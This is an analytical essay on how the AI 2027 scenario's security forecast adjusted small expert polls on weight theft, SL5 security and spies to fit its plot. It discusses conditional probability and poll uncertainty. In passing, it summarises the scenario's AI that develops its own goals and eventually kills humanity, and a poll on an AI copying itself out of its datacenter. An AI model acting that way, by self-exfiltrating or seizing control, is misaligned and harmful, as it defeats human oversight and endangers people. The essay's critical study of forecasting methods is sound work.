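# Adjusting Expert Poll Numbers to Fit a Scenario's Storyline

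## Scenarios, expert polls and conditional probabilities

In January 2025, ten participants in an AI security workshop estimated a 46.9% chance that, if a foreign state stole a leading American AI model in 2027, the US government would find out within a month. In *Security Forecast*, Dean (2025) raised that figure "slightly", arguing that closer government scrutiny fitted the fast AI progress in the scenario the forecast was meant to support. Dean then predicted that the government would find out.

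AI 2027, a scenario that describes with dates how superhuman AI might arrive, draws on expert polls. These polls collect probabilities or opinions from specialists, and pollsters usually report the results as an average or a count. Changing a polled number to better fit a story's assumptions is an adjustment for consistency. The adjustment can be sound, because experts who answered without those assumptions in mind were answering a different question. It can also go wrong, because a coherent story may make its events seem more likely than they are.

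### Exploratory scenarios and scenario forecasts

Many scenarios carry no probabilities. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is a set of five stories for British policymakers. The office chose six important but uncertain factors, such as how fast AI improves, how widely people adopt it and how far states cooperate, and combined different outcomes for each. In "Slow Burn", progress slackens and AI disrupts less than people expected. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and systems that do not act as their makers intended pose severe risks.

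The office calls these scenarios tools for testing policy and rules out any estimate of how likely each one is. Probabilities would be hard to assign anyway, because the office expects the real future to mix elements of several scenarios or to move from one to another, and nobody can divide 100% among overlapping outcomes. The scenarios also leave out any response by the British government, which a forecast would have to include, so that officials can test policies against them.

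Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, produced a similar set for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. Its five scenarios range from a plateau in AI progress to a take-off, and each has two endings. The researchers started with the 512 possible combinations of nine yes-or-no statements about the world and removed those that looked inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy. They dropped one kind of world, in which anyone can download powerful models and no large-scale misuse follows, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. A set chosen on such grounds gives little information about how likely its scenarios are. The think tank considered assigning likelihoods to them but decided against it.

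The think tank chose numbers to fit each scenario's storyline. The computing power used for the largest training run initially grows by a factor of 2.5 a year in the plateau scenario and 3.5 in the take-off scenario. This does no harm, because the think tank presents the figures as descriptions of each scenario and tells readers to look at the differences between scenarios rather than at single values.

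A scenario forecast, by contrast, is a dated, detailed story of the future that its authors offer as a prediction, at least of the main events. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) concede that they depict "one of many possible futures", but they also write that their "goal is predictive accuracy". Any number they fit to the plot is therefore a claim about the world that events can prove wrong.

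AI 2027 is a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, who also wrote the security forecast. Their nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, released it on 3 April 2025. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which uses AI to speed up its own AI research. In February 2027 Chinese spies and hackers steal OpenBrain's best model. The White House responds by adding military and intelligence staff to the company's security team. By May, OpenBrain's contract with the Department of Defense requires security clearances for everyone working on its models. By August the government is wiretapping employees and has contingency plans to take other companies' datacenters and give them to OpenBrain. The company's AI then turns out to have goals of its own, and the story splits into two branches. In the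 "race" branch OpenBrain continues, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, and the AI eventually kills humanity. In the "slowdown" branch the United States brings in outside oversight and builds an AI that obeys a small committee. Dean's security forecast follows the race branch through December 2027.

### Model weights and RAND's security levels

The Chinese operation steals a file of model weights, the numbers that a neural network acquires in training and that encode what it can do. The American research organisation RAND (2024) singled out weights for protection because nearly everything expensive about a model goes into producing them. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Running a model of that period cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A thief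 with the weights pays only to run the model, and can use it without its maker's restrictions or monitoring.

RAND sorted attackers into five classes and defined a security level (SL) by the class that a system can withstand. Dean tabulates the classes with their resources:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | What one attack may draw on |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 and several days |
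| SL2 | Professional hackers making untargeted or low-priority attempts | Up to $10,000 and several weeks |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Up to $1 million, several months, about 10 experienced people |
| SL4 | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies in standard operations | Up to $10 million, a year, about 100 people |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Up to $1 billion, several years, about 1,000 people |

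SL5 matters most for the polls but is the least clearly defined level. RAND's definition requires only a plausible claim that the system would thwart most top-priority operations. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and expected that reaching it would require help from the national security community. The experts it interviewed disagreed about what the top levels require. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever significantly hinder the strongest ones. Two respondents who both give SL5 a 40% chance by some date may therefore mean different levels of security.

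Dean's version for the theft of weights, WSL5, has a sharper threshold, which is a 95% chance of defeating a top-priority state operation to steal the weights in under two months. In the scenario, OpenBrain is at WSL3 at the end of 2026 and reaches WSL5 a year later. Real work toward SL5 has a slower schedule. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) wrote *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft standard, for a task force that wants leading AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They leave open whether companies can vet their own staff well enough without the government. The 2028 or 2029 date is a goal, not a forecast, but it comes from people working to meet it.

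### Unconditional and conditional probability

An unconditional probability is how likely an event is considering all possible futures, while a conditional probability is how likely it is if some stated condition holds.

Suppose a commuter thinks there is a 20% chance of snow tomorrow. The train runs late on 60% of snowy mornings and on 10% of the others. The conditional probability of a late train, given snow, is 60%. To get the unconditional probability, the commuter averages over both kinds of morning and weights each by its chance:

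P(late) = P(snow) × P(late | snow) + P(no snow) × P(late | no snow) = 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2

The upright bar means "given", so the train has a 20% chance of being late, and a 60% chance if it snows. Both figures are right. Someone writing a story about a snowy morning should use the 60%, while someone deciding tonight whether to set an earlier alarm needs the 20%. The gap between the two figures depends on how likely snow is. If the chance of snow is 90%, the unconditional figure rises to 55%, and the story writer needs to add only five points to get the figure for a snowy morning.

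The workshop question about detecting a theft was already conditional on a state having stolen the weights in 2027. It did not ask respondents to suppose rapid AI progress or a government already heavily involved in the company. Each respondent therefore had to average, knowingly or not, over fast and slow versions of 2027. Dean's story includes only a fast version, which is a reason to adjust the number. The size of the adjustment depends on the pace the ten respondents expected. If most of them expected something like the AI 2027 pace, their answers already included most of the effect, and a further increase would count it twice.

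Forecasters can avoid the ambiguity by stating the condition next to the number, so that readers who doubt the condition know to discount the result. AI 2027 does this when it forecasts how fast AI will improve once it can do the work of the best human programmers. Its published distributions are conditional on AI reaching that milestone in March 2027. The same group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives dates conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible.

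### Mean, median and mode

Forecasts of dates bring in another ambiguity, because there are several ways to boil a spread of possible dates down to one. Take a kitchen renovation. The builder will most likely finish in week 6, can hardly finish sooner, and might run very late:

| Finishing week | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 14 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 30% | 15% | 15% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

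The mode, the single most likely value, is week 6. The median, the point by which the event is as likely as not to have happened, is week 8, because the chance of finishing is 45% by week 7 and 60% by week 8. The mean, the average weighted by probability, is a little over nine weeks because the two worst cases raise it. A builder who promises week 6, the most likely week, will still miss it 70% of the time.

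Possible arrival dates for a new technology are lopsided in the same way, because it cannot arrive before today but may take decades. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note to AI 2027 saying that, when they published, 2027 was their modal year for artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human breadth) and their medians were somewhat later. For the narrower milestone of a superhuman programmer, Lifland's median was 2030. So a group can set a story in 2027 even though at least one member thinks a central event in it will probably happen later.

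In January 2026 the AI Futures Project complained, in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had compared its old modal prediction with a new one based on median parameters. Comparing a mode with a median can make a forecast appear to move later even if nobody has changed their mind. The group acknowledged that it had not reported its old medians very prominently.

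Polls have their own version of the problem, since an average can hide how much experts differ. If ten experts all answer 47%, the mean is 47%, but it is also 47% if five answer 5% and five answer 89%. Everyone in the first group thinks the matter is close to a coin toss, while the second group is sharply divided, so a forecaster who adjusts its average is taking a side in a dispute. Other polls count how many people agree with a statement instead of averaging probabilities. In another of the workshop polls that Dean used, 21 of 27 people agreed that a state would "most likely" steal an American company's leading model before 2030. That 78% is the share of people who agreed, and any one of them might have put the probability at 55% or 95%.

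### A poll answer and a scenario entry

A poll answer assigns probability across many possible futures. The average respondent puts 46.9% on those in which the government learns of the theft within a month. A scenario describes only one future, so its writers have to decide whether the government finds out.

At 46.9%, an author who always chooses the more likely outcome would have the government miss the one-month mark. Adding just over three points reverses that. In AI 2027, a monitoring system notices the transfer and OpenBrain's leaders tell the White House, which leads to much of the later government involvement. A small change to a probability near one half can thus redirect a plot, while the same change at 10% or 90% would not. This conversion also applies to dates. The workshop put the chance that a very large AI computing cluster would meet SL5 before 2028 at less than one half. Dean,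 again citing the pace of the story, moved this up and placed WSL5 around the end of 2027.

A reader told only that the government finds out within four weeks cannot tell whether the estimated probability was 51% or 95%. A story can also be improbable even if every step is plausible, because each added detail is another thing that could turn out otherwise.

As the snow example shows, a forecaster may adjust a polled number to fit a storyline when the experts were not already making the scenario's assumptions, and only by as much as those assumptions change the odds. It is harder to tell whether the story has distorted the number instead. A forecaster who has worked for months on a coherent plot may come to think its events are more likely than the assumptions warrant, and this can't be detected from the adjusted figure alone. Detecting it requires evidence from outside the story, such as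 probabilities from experts who were shown the scenario's assumptions before answering, or a record of how adjusted forecasts turned out.

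## Expert polls and adjusted numbers in the AI 2027 security forecast

Dean's forecast gives values for a series of dates between December 2024 and December 2027. The values include the security levels of OpenBrain and its Chinese rival DeepCent, the number of spies inside each company, and how much each side's sabotage slows the other's research. Most of them come from extrapolated trends or Dean's own judgment. For some, Dean also had answers from security professionals. The footnotes and an appendix of raw data record those answers and how Dean used them.

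### The two polls

On 16 November 2024, thirty people took part in a scenario-planning session at FAR.Labs, a shared office for AI safety work in Berkeley, California. An anonymous poll asked whether they agreed with three statements. Dean reports a response rate of 90%, which matches the 27 answers to each statement in the raw data:

| Statement (shortened) | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
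| A state will most likely steal a US company's frontier model weights before 2030 | 21 | 4 | 2 |
| No AI company will reach SL5 for its weights without legal pressure and help from the US government | 17 | 5 | 5 |
| If AI security became the government's top defense priority, with over $100 billion, a whole frontier AI effort could reach SL5 in under six months | 6 | 6 | 15 |

The respondents probably came from the AI Security Forum's *AI Security and Global Catastrophic Risk Workshop*, a one-day event at FAR.Labs on the same date. Its organizers wanted experienced security practitioners, especially from hardware engineering or fields such as defense and finance. Applicants didn't need to know anything about AI, and the organizers planned to introduce them to the arguments that it could cause a global catastrophe. These practitioners are well placed to judge whether a state can steal a large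 file from a datacenter. They have less of an advantage in predicting how quickly AI will improve or how the White House would respond to a theft. People who spend a Saturday learning about catastrophic risks may also rate those risks higher than their colleagues do.

Dean used the November results without adjusting them, as general support for the story's theft by a state and heavy government role. Dean calls the second result a consensus that companies will probably need government assistance, although ten of the 27 did not agree. That statement also combines legal pressure with government help, so someone who thought a company needed only one of them could reasonably have answered either way. The statement about theft covers the period up to the end of 2029, so the poll gives no information about AI 2027's choice of February 2027 for the theft.

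Ten people took part in the second poll, over Zoom, on 23 January 2025. They estimated probabilities and quantities instead of agreeing or disagreeing. Dean gives one figure per question without saying whether it is a mean or a median. The decimals suggest a mean, because the median of ten whole percentages always ends in .0 or .5. Dean's citation again mentions a 90% response rate, which could mean that only nine people answered, but ten is more likely because nine whole percentages can't average 41.5, one of the published results.

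The January figures on detecting a theft, on a government push to SL5 and on the security of a large cluster appear only in footnotes. In the main text, Dean expects the US government to learn of the theft within a month. Readers who skip the footnotes will not learn that the average respondent thought this slightly less likely than not. Dean deserves credit for publishing the wording of the questions, the original results and the reasons for changing them, because without those footnotes nobody outside the project could tell that the numbers had been changed.

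### From poll results to scenario entries

The January answers correspond to these entries in the forecast:

| Question (shortened) | Poll result | Dean's stated reason or reading | Scenario entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| If a state steals US frontier weights in 2027, will the US government find out in under a month? | 46.9% | Raised "slightly", because government scrutiny fits fast AI progress | It finds out within 4 weeks |
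| If the US government learns that China stole an AI that scores 100% on Cybench, will it urgently raise security to SL5 within 6 months? | 32.8% | None beyond the poll result | About 12 months |
| Will the Stargate cluster, or one of similar size, meet SL5 before 2028? | 41.5% | Raised, because AI progress and government involvement come faster in the story | WSL5 around the end of 2027 |
| Will 200 top researchers in a US government project include a foreign spy or coerced person, despite selection to avoid this? | 51.0% | Read as even odds | One in August 2027 |
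| The same for a Chinese government project | 31.7% | Read as 30% | None in August 2027 |
| How large a lead in hacking ability does the US need to gain an extra month on China within three months by sabotage? | 23.2 times | Read as roughly 10 to 50 times | 50 times in December 2027, with China slowed by 40% |

### Detection of the theft

Dean does not give the raised probability of detection, but any increase of more than 3.1 points makes discovery the likelier outcome.

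In the story by Kokotajlo and colleagues, the president responds to the theft by authorizing cyberattacks on DeepCent. Dean also names the discovery of the theft as one reason the government helps the company toward WSL5, an effort that takes about 12 months. If the government had learned of the theft in August 2027 and only then stepped in, the same effort would have run until August 2028, and the entry that puts WSL5 at the end of 2027 would need a different justification. Adjusting one probability by a few points can therefore support several later entries.

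The reason for the adjustment is partly circular. Most of the government's involvement with OpenBrain comes after the theft, largely because the White House knows about it, so that involvement can't be a reason to expect the discovery. Only officials' earlier contact with the company can count as a reason. The Department of Defense begins contracting with OpenBrain in late 2026, a few dozen officials know what the model can do, and OpenBrain presents it to the National Security Council in the month of the theft.

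Besides, OpenBrain's own monitoring system uncovers the theft, not government scrutiny. The monitor is an older OpenBrain model, so fast AI progress helps with detection. That supports a higher probability, though it is not the argument in Dean's footnote. Close ties with the government could also matter, because a defense contractor has more reason to report a theft quickly.

The entry looks milder as a central estimate of the discovery date. A 46.9% chance of discovery within a month puts the median a little after one month. Moving the median to four weeks would be a small change, and a forecaster who expects more monitoring than the respondents did could easily defend it. In the story, however, company leaders hear of the transfer as soon as the monitor flags it and pass the news on, with no sign of a delay of weeks. The poll had no question about how likely such an early discovery was,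 but it can't be more likely than discovery within a month.

### Six months and twelve months

The respondents gave a 32.8% chance that the government would intervene urgently and get security to SL5 within six months of learning about a theft. Dean writes that "we therefore make an estimate of 12 months". This inference requires an extra assumption, because the probability for one deadline does not determine when the probability reaches 50%.

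The simplest assumption is that the chance of success stays the same from month to month. After six months there is a 67.2% chance that the effort has not succeeded. After another six months this falls to 0.672 × 0.672, or about 45%, so the chance of SL5 within a year is 55%. The halfway point comes at about ten and a half months. Other assumptions fit the poll result equally well:

| Assumption | When SL5 becomes as likely as not |
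|---|---|
| The monthly chance starts near zero and rises steadily, as in a construction project | About 8 months |
| The monthly chance stays the same | About 10.5 months |
| The monthly chance stays the same, but in 40% of cases the government never intervenes or never succeeds | About 13.5 months |
| The same, but in 55% of cases it never intervenes or never succeeds | Never |

Dean's estimate of twelve months is reasonable because it lies inside this range, but the ten respondents did not give that figure themselves. The question also combined uncertainty about whether the government would intervene urgently with uncertainty about how long the work would take. In a story where the government has already decided to intervene, a 30% answer could therefore support a long delay if the respondent expected a slow project, or a short one if the respondent expected a quick project that the government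 would probably never start.

The November poll helps a little because its third statement assumed the decision and a very large budget. Fifteen of 27 people disagreed that such an effort could reach SL5 in under six months. This supports a figure above six months but doesn't favor 12 months over 18 or 36.

Other sources suggest that how long such an upgrade takes depends mostly on preparation. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, wrote in 2024 that the measures in RAND's report could take five years to put in place. Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to, but only after years of preparation. Their draft covers the parts with the longest lead times, such as facilities and hardware, and they warn that companies cannot add these on short notice. A 12-month push from WSL3 would therefore require either that much of this work was already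 under way or that advanced AI made it much faster.

The starting date of the 12 months matters too. In Dean's forecast, the move from WSL3 to WSL5 takes all of 2027, but China doesn't steal the model until February. The theft is supposed to prompt the government's effort, and 12 months from then would end in early 2028.

The condition in the question, at least, matches the story, so the respondents were thinking about the theft of roughly the right kind of model. Cybench is a set of 40 problems from professional-level hacking competitions, and Dean has OpenBrain's best model solving all of them by December 2026. Anthropic's Mythos has since become the first real model to complete the set, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*.

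### SL5 before 2028

The third adjusted result is the 41.5% chance that Stargate, the datacenter project OpenAI and its partners announced in January 2025, or a similarly sized cluster would meet SL5 before 2028. In Dean's entry, the leading American effort reaches WSL5 "right around the end of 2027".

The date is so close to the question's deadline that it is easiest to read as a median. The median falls exactly at the end of 2027 if the chance of SL5 before 2028 rises to 50%, an increase of 8.5 points, which is nearly three times the minimum for detection. Dean does not say whether the adjusted probability is near 50% or well above it.

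The respondents' answer about a government intervention gives some support for an increase of about this size. If the government learns of the theft in mid-February 2027 and the monthly chance of reaching SL5 stays constant, a probability of 32.8% after six months grows to about 50% by the end of December. This calculation supports the date better than Dean's general appeal to a faster timeline does, because it uses what the same people expected after a discovered theft. It still assumes that the rate is constant and that respondents had the same thing in mind when they answered both questions.

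The poll question and the scenario entry also concern different security levels. Respondents considered whether a cluster would meet RAND's loosely defined SL5. Dean's WSL5 covers only the weights, but its 95% threshold makes it stricter. It is hard to say which level is more likely to be reached by the end of 2027. Part of the gap between 41.5% and the scenario entry may come from this difference rather than from the story's assumptions.

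Dean has a separate scale for algorithmic secrets, the ideas and methods behind a model. The text gives 2028 as the expected date for reaching the top level on that scale, after three to six months of further work, but the raw data put OpenBrain there in December 2027. A reader checking SL5 as a whole against the forecast would get a different answer depending on whether they used the text or the raw data.

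### Spies and sabotage

Dean used the answers about spies with little change. In the forecast for August 2027, each company has 200 employees with access to its most important secrets. One of those employees is compromised at OpenBrain and none at DeepCent.

The American result was 51.0%. Dean calls it "even odds" in the raw data, but writes in the main text that a spy among the 200 "seems likely". In the story, several spies work among the researchers who know about Agent-2 in February. Only one remains in May, and the government catches that spy in August by wiretapping employees. By then China has learned the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4. If the poll average had been two points lower, a story that left out everything below 50% would not have included this spy.

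In this case, though, the entry does not rest on the poll alone. Dean starts from a rate of 0.5% compromised employees in the United States, which roughly matches the share of spies among the thousand most important people on the Manhattan Project. At that rate, 200 employees would include one spy on average. If each employee's chance is independent of the others', the probability of at least one spy is 63%:

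1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Under the same assumption of independence, a 51.0% chance of at least one spy corresponds to an average of about 0.7 spies, and 31.7% corresponds to about 0.4. Rounded to whole people, these give one spy in the American company and none in the Chinese one. The American poll result would have to fall below about 39% before the count rounded to zero. If the author was rounding a count, the American entry is therefore less fragile than it would be if the author was asking whether at least one spy is more likely than not, since 51.0% is only one point above that cutoff.

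The question also asked about foreign spies of any nationality in a government project. Dean summarizes the answer as the chance that China infiltrates an American project, but a Russian spy would count too, so the chance of a Chinese one should be somewhat lower. In the story, however, OpenBrain remains a private company, and its employees do not need security clearances until May 2027. Weaker vetting would raise the chance of a spy.

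The question about sabotage used a measure that Dean calls the hacking horizon, which is how long a top five-person team would take to do a task that an AI completes in half of its attempts. Respondents imagined that China's AI had a horizon of one day, and estimated how long the American AI's horizon would need to be for sabotage to extend the American lead by a month within three months. The average answer was 23.2 days.

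Dean turned this into a required advantage of roughly 10 to 50 times, and treated an extra month in three as a slowdown of about a third. In the forecast, OpenBrain's advantage is 2.4 times in April 2027, 4 times in August and 50 times in December, which slows DeepCent by 3%, 10% and 40% respectively. Sabotage thus stays weak in the scenario until the advantage passes the level that respondents thought necessary. This is consistent with the story, in which the American cyberattacks in February fail to do serious immediate damage.

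This use of the poll assumes that only the ratio between the two horizons matters. The respondents compared a one-day horizon with one of about three weeks. By December 2027, DeepCent's horizon is 4,000 hours and OpenBrain's is 200,000, and AI systems that capable may also be much better at defense. An average can also depend heavily on one person's answer. If nine people had answered 10 days and the tenth had answered 142, the mean would be 23.2 and the median would be 10. Dean's wide range of 10 to 50 is sensible for a number like this.

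In the section on loss of control, Dean lowered the chance that DeepCent's AI would copy itself out of its datacenter in December 2027 from 50% to 10%, because the poll question had assumed SL4 security and the story has WSL5 in place by then. This is the only one of these adjustments for which Dean gives both the old and the new probability.

### What ten answers can support

A poll of ten people would produce a different average if it had reached ten other people from the same field. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, a range built so that, over many repeated samples, 95% of such ranges would contain the average of the whole group. For a small sample, the textbook chapter *Confidence Intervals* gives the margin on either side of the mean as

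E = t × s / √n

where n is the number of answers, s is their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread, and t is a multiplier that grows as the sample gets smaller. For ten answers, the tables of NIST, the American standards institute, put t at 2.26.

Dean did not publish the individual answers, so nobody outside the project can calculate s. As an illustration, suppose it was 25 percentage points, which is plausible for a question on which experts disagree. The margin is then

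2.26 × 25 / √10 ≈ 18 points

and the interval around 41.5% runs from about 24% to 59%. With the same assumed spread, the interval for detection runs from 29% to 65%, and the one for a spy in the American project from 33% to 69%. All three include values on both sides of one half.

These margins are much larger than the 3.1 points that separate the detection result from 50%. The whole interval around 46.9% would stay below 50% only if the standard deviation were no more than about 4 points, which would require nearly all ten people to give almost the same answer. With a standard deviation of 25 points, a poll would need about 250 respondents to distinguish 46.9% from 50%. If one of the ten people had given an answer 31 points higher, the result would have been 50%.

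The poll was too small to show whether expert opinion was above or below 50%, so it would be unfair to say that Dean overruled the experts by having the government find out. For the same reason, the poll can't support the entry, which has to rest on Dean's argument about monitoring and government involvement. The 32.8% result is a little more informative. Its interval under the same assumption runs from 15% to 51%, so experts as a group probably thought that SL5 within six months was less likely than not.

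The comparison between American and Chinese spies may be firmer than its two intervals suggest. The same people answered both questions, so the strength of the evidence depends on how much each person's two answers differed. Even ten answers are decent evidence of a real difference in opinion if nearly all of them gave the Chinese project a lower probability, but the evidence is weak if two people gave it a far lower probability and the other eight saw no difference. The averages of 51.0% and 31.7% are compatible with both patterns.

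The interval also leaves out errors that a larger sample would not fix. People who join a forecasting session on AI security are likely to have unusual views on the subject, so the ten are unlikely to be a random sample of a wider group of experts. They may also have understood the question in different ways.

A similar exercise shows how easily that assumption can fail. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with help from AI models of different abilities. They invited twenty experts, and seven answered every question. The experts first gave their own estimates with short reasons, then discussed them in groups and revised them. Even so, the researchers had to exclude the responses of two experts who had misread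 the question.

Misreadings like this could easily have affected the January poll, whose questions involved SL5, conditions about a future theft, and several events at once. If two of the ten people had misunderstood the question about detection and answered 30 points too low, the average would have been 6 points too low, about twice the gap between the average and 50%. Murray and colleagues also found that their experts disagreed widely, and they published the anonymous individual estimates in an appendix. Dean could have done the same, since the AI 2027 polls were also anonymous. Readers could then have used the real spread instead of the assumed 25 points.

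## What the authors of AI 2027 say about the story and the numbers

Dean explained why the poll numbers were raised, but not how much of the story had been written by then. If the team had already written the scene in which the White House learns of the theft, raising the 46.9% figure made it fit the existing plot. If the team hadn't yet settled the scene, the reasoning behind the increase may also have helped them decide what to write. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Alexander have each described how the project went, and their accounts make it more likely that the scene was written first.

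### Parallel drafts

AI 2027 came with five research supplements. Besides Dean's on security, they covered computing power, timelines (when AI will match the best human programmers), takeoff (how fast it improves after that) and the goals that AI systems may acquire. After publication, Kokotajlo went over the project's history with Lifland. He reported that the team had worked on the story and the supplements in parallel, revising both for months while its members' own views changed. Some supplements affected the story much more than others:

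| Supplement | Effect on the story, according to Kokotajlo |
|---|---|
| Computing power | The team imported the figures directly, starting from a first version in early 2024 |
| AI goals | Early versions largely decided which goals the story's AI has |
| Takeoff | It helped the team choose milestones and set how much AI speeds up research at each. He and Lifland could not clearly remember whether it changed the pace |
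| Security | Somewhere between a check and a direct input, with no large changes |
| Timelines | Kokotajlo's own estimate set the date, and the published model came later |

Lifland described how the work was divided in an August 2026 interview about AI 2027, episode 50 of the podcast AXRP. He wrote the first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo, and Larsen joined around the middle of that year. Dean worked part-time for most of the project, made the compute and security forecasts, and helped write the parts of the story that used them. The person who decided how far to adjust the poll numbers therefore also knew what would fit the story.

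According to Kokotajlo, the security work confirmed that a theft of model weights was likely and informed decisions about matters such as cyberattacks. The dates are consistent with this modest role, since Kokotajlo has said that the team finished its draft in December 2024 and then spent months editing it. The ten-person poll took place on 23 January 2025, so its answers could have influenced the draft only during editing. Unless the team added the discovery of the theft during that period, Dean was comparing 46.9% with a scene that had already been written.

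A check supports a story only if a bad result would have led the team to change the story. Kokotajlo says the team would have rewritten the scenario if they had concluded from the timelines model that 2027 was implausible. That test is easy to pass, since a year can be plausible without being likely. He names no result that would have made the team rewrite the theft or its discovery.

### Why the story stayed in 2027

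The year in the title has the best-documented history of any number in AI 2027. When writing began in January 2024, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027, so the team set the story there. Lifland recalls that Kokotajlo thought AI models were already good at most things except long tasks with many steps, and that companies had barely begun training them on those. Kokotajlo thought increasing this training by a few more factors of ten might be enough for AGI. He also relied on a crude early version of what became the "benchmarks and gaps" model, which estimates when AI will master a test of research engineering, then adds time for the skills the test doesn't cover.

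Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic developed the model further, and Kokotajlo moved his median to 2028 partly because of it. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* collects his dated statements, which place the change between January and February 2025, after the draft was finished and shortly before publication. The team considered moving the whole story back by about a year. Kokotajlo says they decided against it because it would have taken a lot of extra time and would hardly have changed the implications. Besides, 2027 was still his modal year.

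Alexander gave much the same explanation at the launch. In *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he wrote that the date stayed because it was Kokotajlo's modal prediction "and because it would be annoying to change". He suggested that readers think of the story as an 80th percentile fast scenario, faster than about 80% of the possibilities.

The team changed its standard for choosing the date. It picked 2027 because that was Kokotajlo's median, and kept it because it was his mode. Either standard is defensible, but a team that can switch between them after seeing new evidence can keep its date even when its opinion changes considerably. The mode can also stay the same while later dates become more likely. In the kitchen example, if the builder moves the 15% chance of finishing in week 7 to week 14, the median goes from week 8 to week 9 and the mode stays at week 6.

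Other members of the team expected AGI later still. Lifland's median at publication was 2031, and Alexander's was in the late 2020s or early 2030s. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, an April 2025 response, noted that nobody associated with the project, except perhaps Jurkovic, seemed to expect events to move as fast as they do in the story.

The authors' views have since moved in both directions. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put measured progress at roughly 65% of the story's pace. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues again expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). If that happens, 2027 will have been a good choice of date, but avoiding the work of a rewrite was not evidence for it.

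### Which numbers were cheap to change

In the AXRP interview, Lifland said the team could easily adjust the compute figures after writing a passage, usually without changing anything else. But moving the story to 2028 or 2029, or making the takeoff twice as fast or twice as slow, would have been "a pretty large amount of work", so the team made few such changes. The takeoff forecast affected the spacing of the milestones, but Lifland said the timelines and takeoff supplements were otherwise mainly an explanation of the team's reasoning.

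The difference comes from how much of the plot depends on each number. The team can lower OpenBrain's electricity use by a tenth by editing one figure in a side panel, but if it moves the takeoff by a year, it has to reconsider the theft, the Pentagon contract, the size of every datacenter and how far China has fallen behind. A year's delay would also move the vote on whether to slow down from October 2027 to just before a presidential election. Kokotajlo may be right that the broad lessons would survive, but some officials in the story would have very different incentives.

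Kokotajlo and colleagues also wrote the scenario one period at a time, which makes early choices hard to undo. They worked through to an ending, scrapped the result and started over. That gave them one chance to change everything easily, but Kokotajlo's median estimate moved after they had finished their draft.

So the numbers that the most plot depends on change least with new evidence. No plot depended on Lifland's personal forecast, and he moved it from 2031 to 2033 within about three months of publication, while the story kept its original year. That year was also in the title by then, and Kokotajlo was reluctant even to rename the story, which he considered a burdensome way to repeat what the team had been saying all along. At one point he planned a second scenario for Lifland's later median instead.

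This resistance to change favors whatever date the authors built the draft around. It does not by itself favor fast progress, because rewriting would have been just as tedious if the evidence had pointed to 2026. The draft's date was 2027, Kokotajlo's median when writing began, although Lifland's median was then 2038 and had fallen only to 2031 by publication.

The same is true when a poll conflicts with the plot. When the respondents gave discovery of the theft slightly less than even odds, Dean could raise the number in a one-sentence footnote, or the team could rewrite the White House's response and much of what follows from it. None of the authors has said that this influenced the security adjustments, and Dean's argument from faster progress may be entirely sincere. But the argument also let the team avoid the rewrite, which is a reason to examine it more closely than one that would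 have given him months of work.

### Did the supplements produce the story?

An error in a supplement's model undermines the story if the team derived the story from that model. If the team built the model afterwards, the story may still hold despite the error, but its agreement with the model was never strong evidence for it.

Oliver Habryka, whose organization Lightcone Infrastructure built the AI 2027 website, thinks the debate should be about the scenario itself. He regards most of the supplements as essays that help explain the intuitions behind it. In his opinion, the curve-fitting in the timelines supplement caused almost none of the team's beliefs and was closer to the rough estimate a blogger makes halfway through a post to check that an idea isn't absurd. Habryka argues that people who forecast something this complicated have a mental model that covers far more cases than any formal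 one. He wishes the team had stated this at the top of the supplements.

A critic agreed with the description and thought it was damaging. Most of the people outside AI research who had discussed AI 2027 with this critic were extremely surprised to hear that the models had not generated the story in any meaningful sense. Kokotajlo replied that this was false, and gave his supplement-by-supplement history when the critic asked for details. He called Habryka's version somewhat accurate and closer to the truth than the critic's, but thought it undersold the research.

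His history shows that no single answer fits all five supplements. A mistake in the compute forecast would become a mistake in the plot, while a mistake in the timelines model would mostly weaken the defense of a date the team had already chosen. The security forecast and the scenario influenced each other. Dean raised poll results because the scenario assumed fast progress, and the team then published the resulting forecast as research supporting the scenario. Any agreement between the two therefore doesn't come from independent sources.

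Kokotajlo gave his account from memory, in a conversation with his co-author Lifland after critics had begun to question the project. Both have an interest in showing that the research mattered, so their least flattering statements are the most credible, such as Kokotajlo's description of his early model as crude and Lifland's admission that changing the date was too much work. Dated records also support their account of the choice of year. Kokotajlo announced his new median in February 2025, and on launch day Alexander explained why they had kept 2027.

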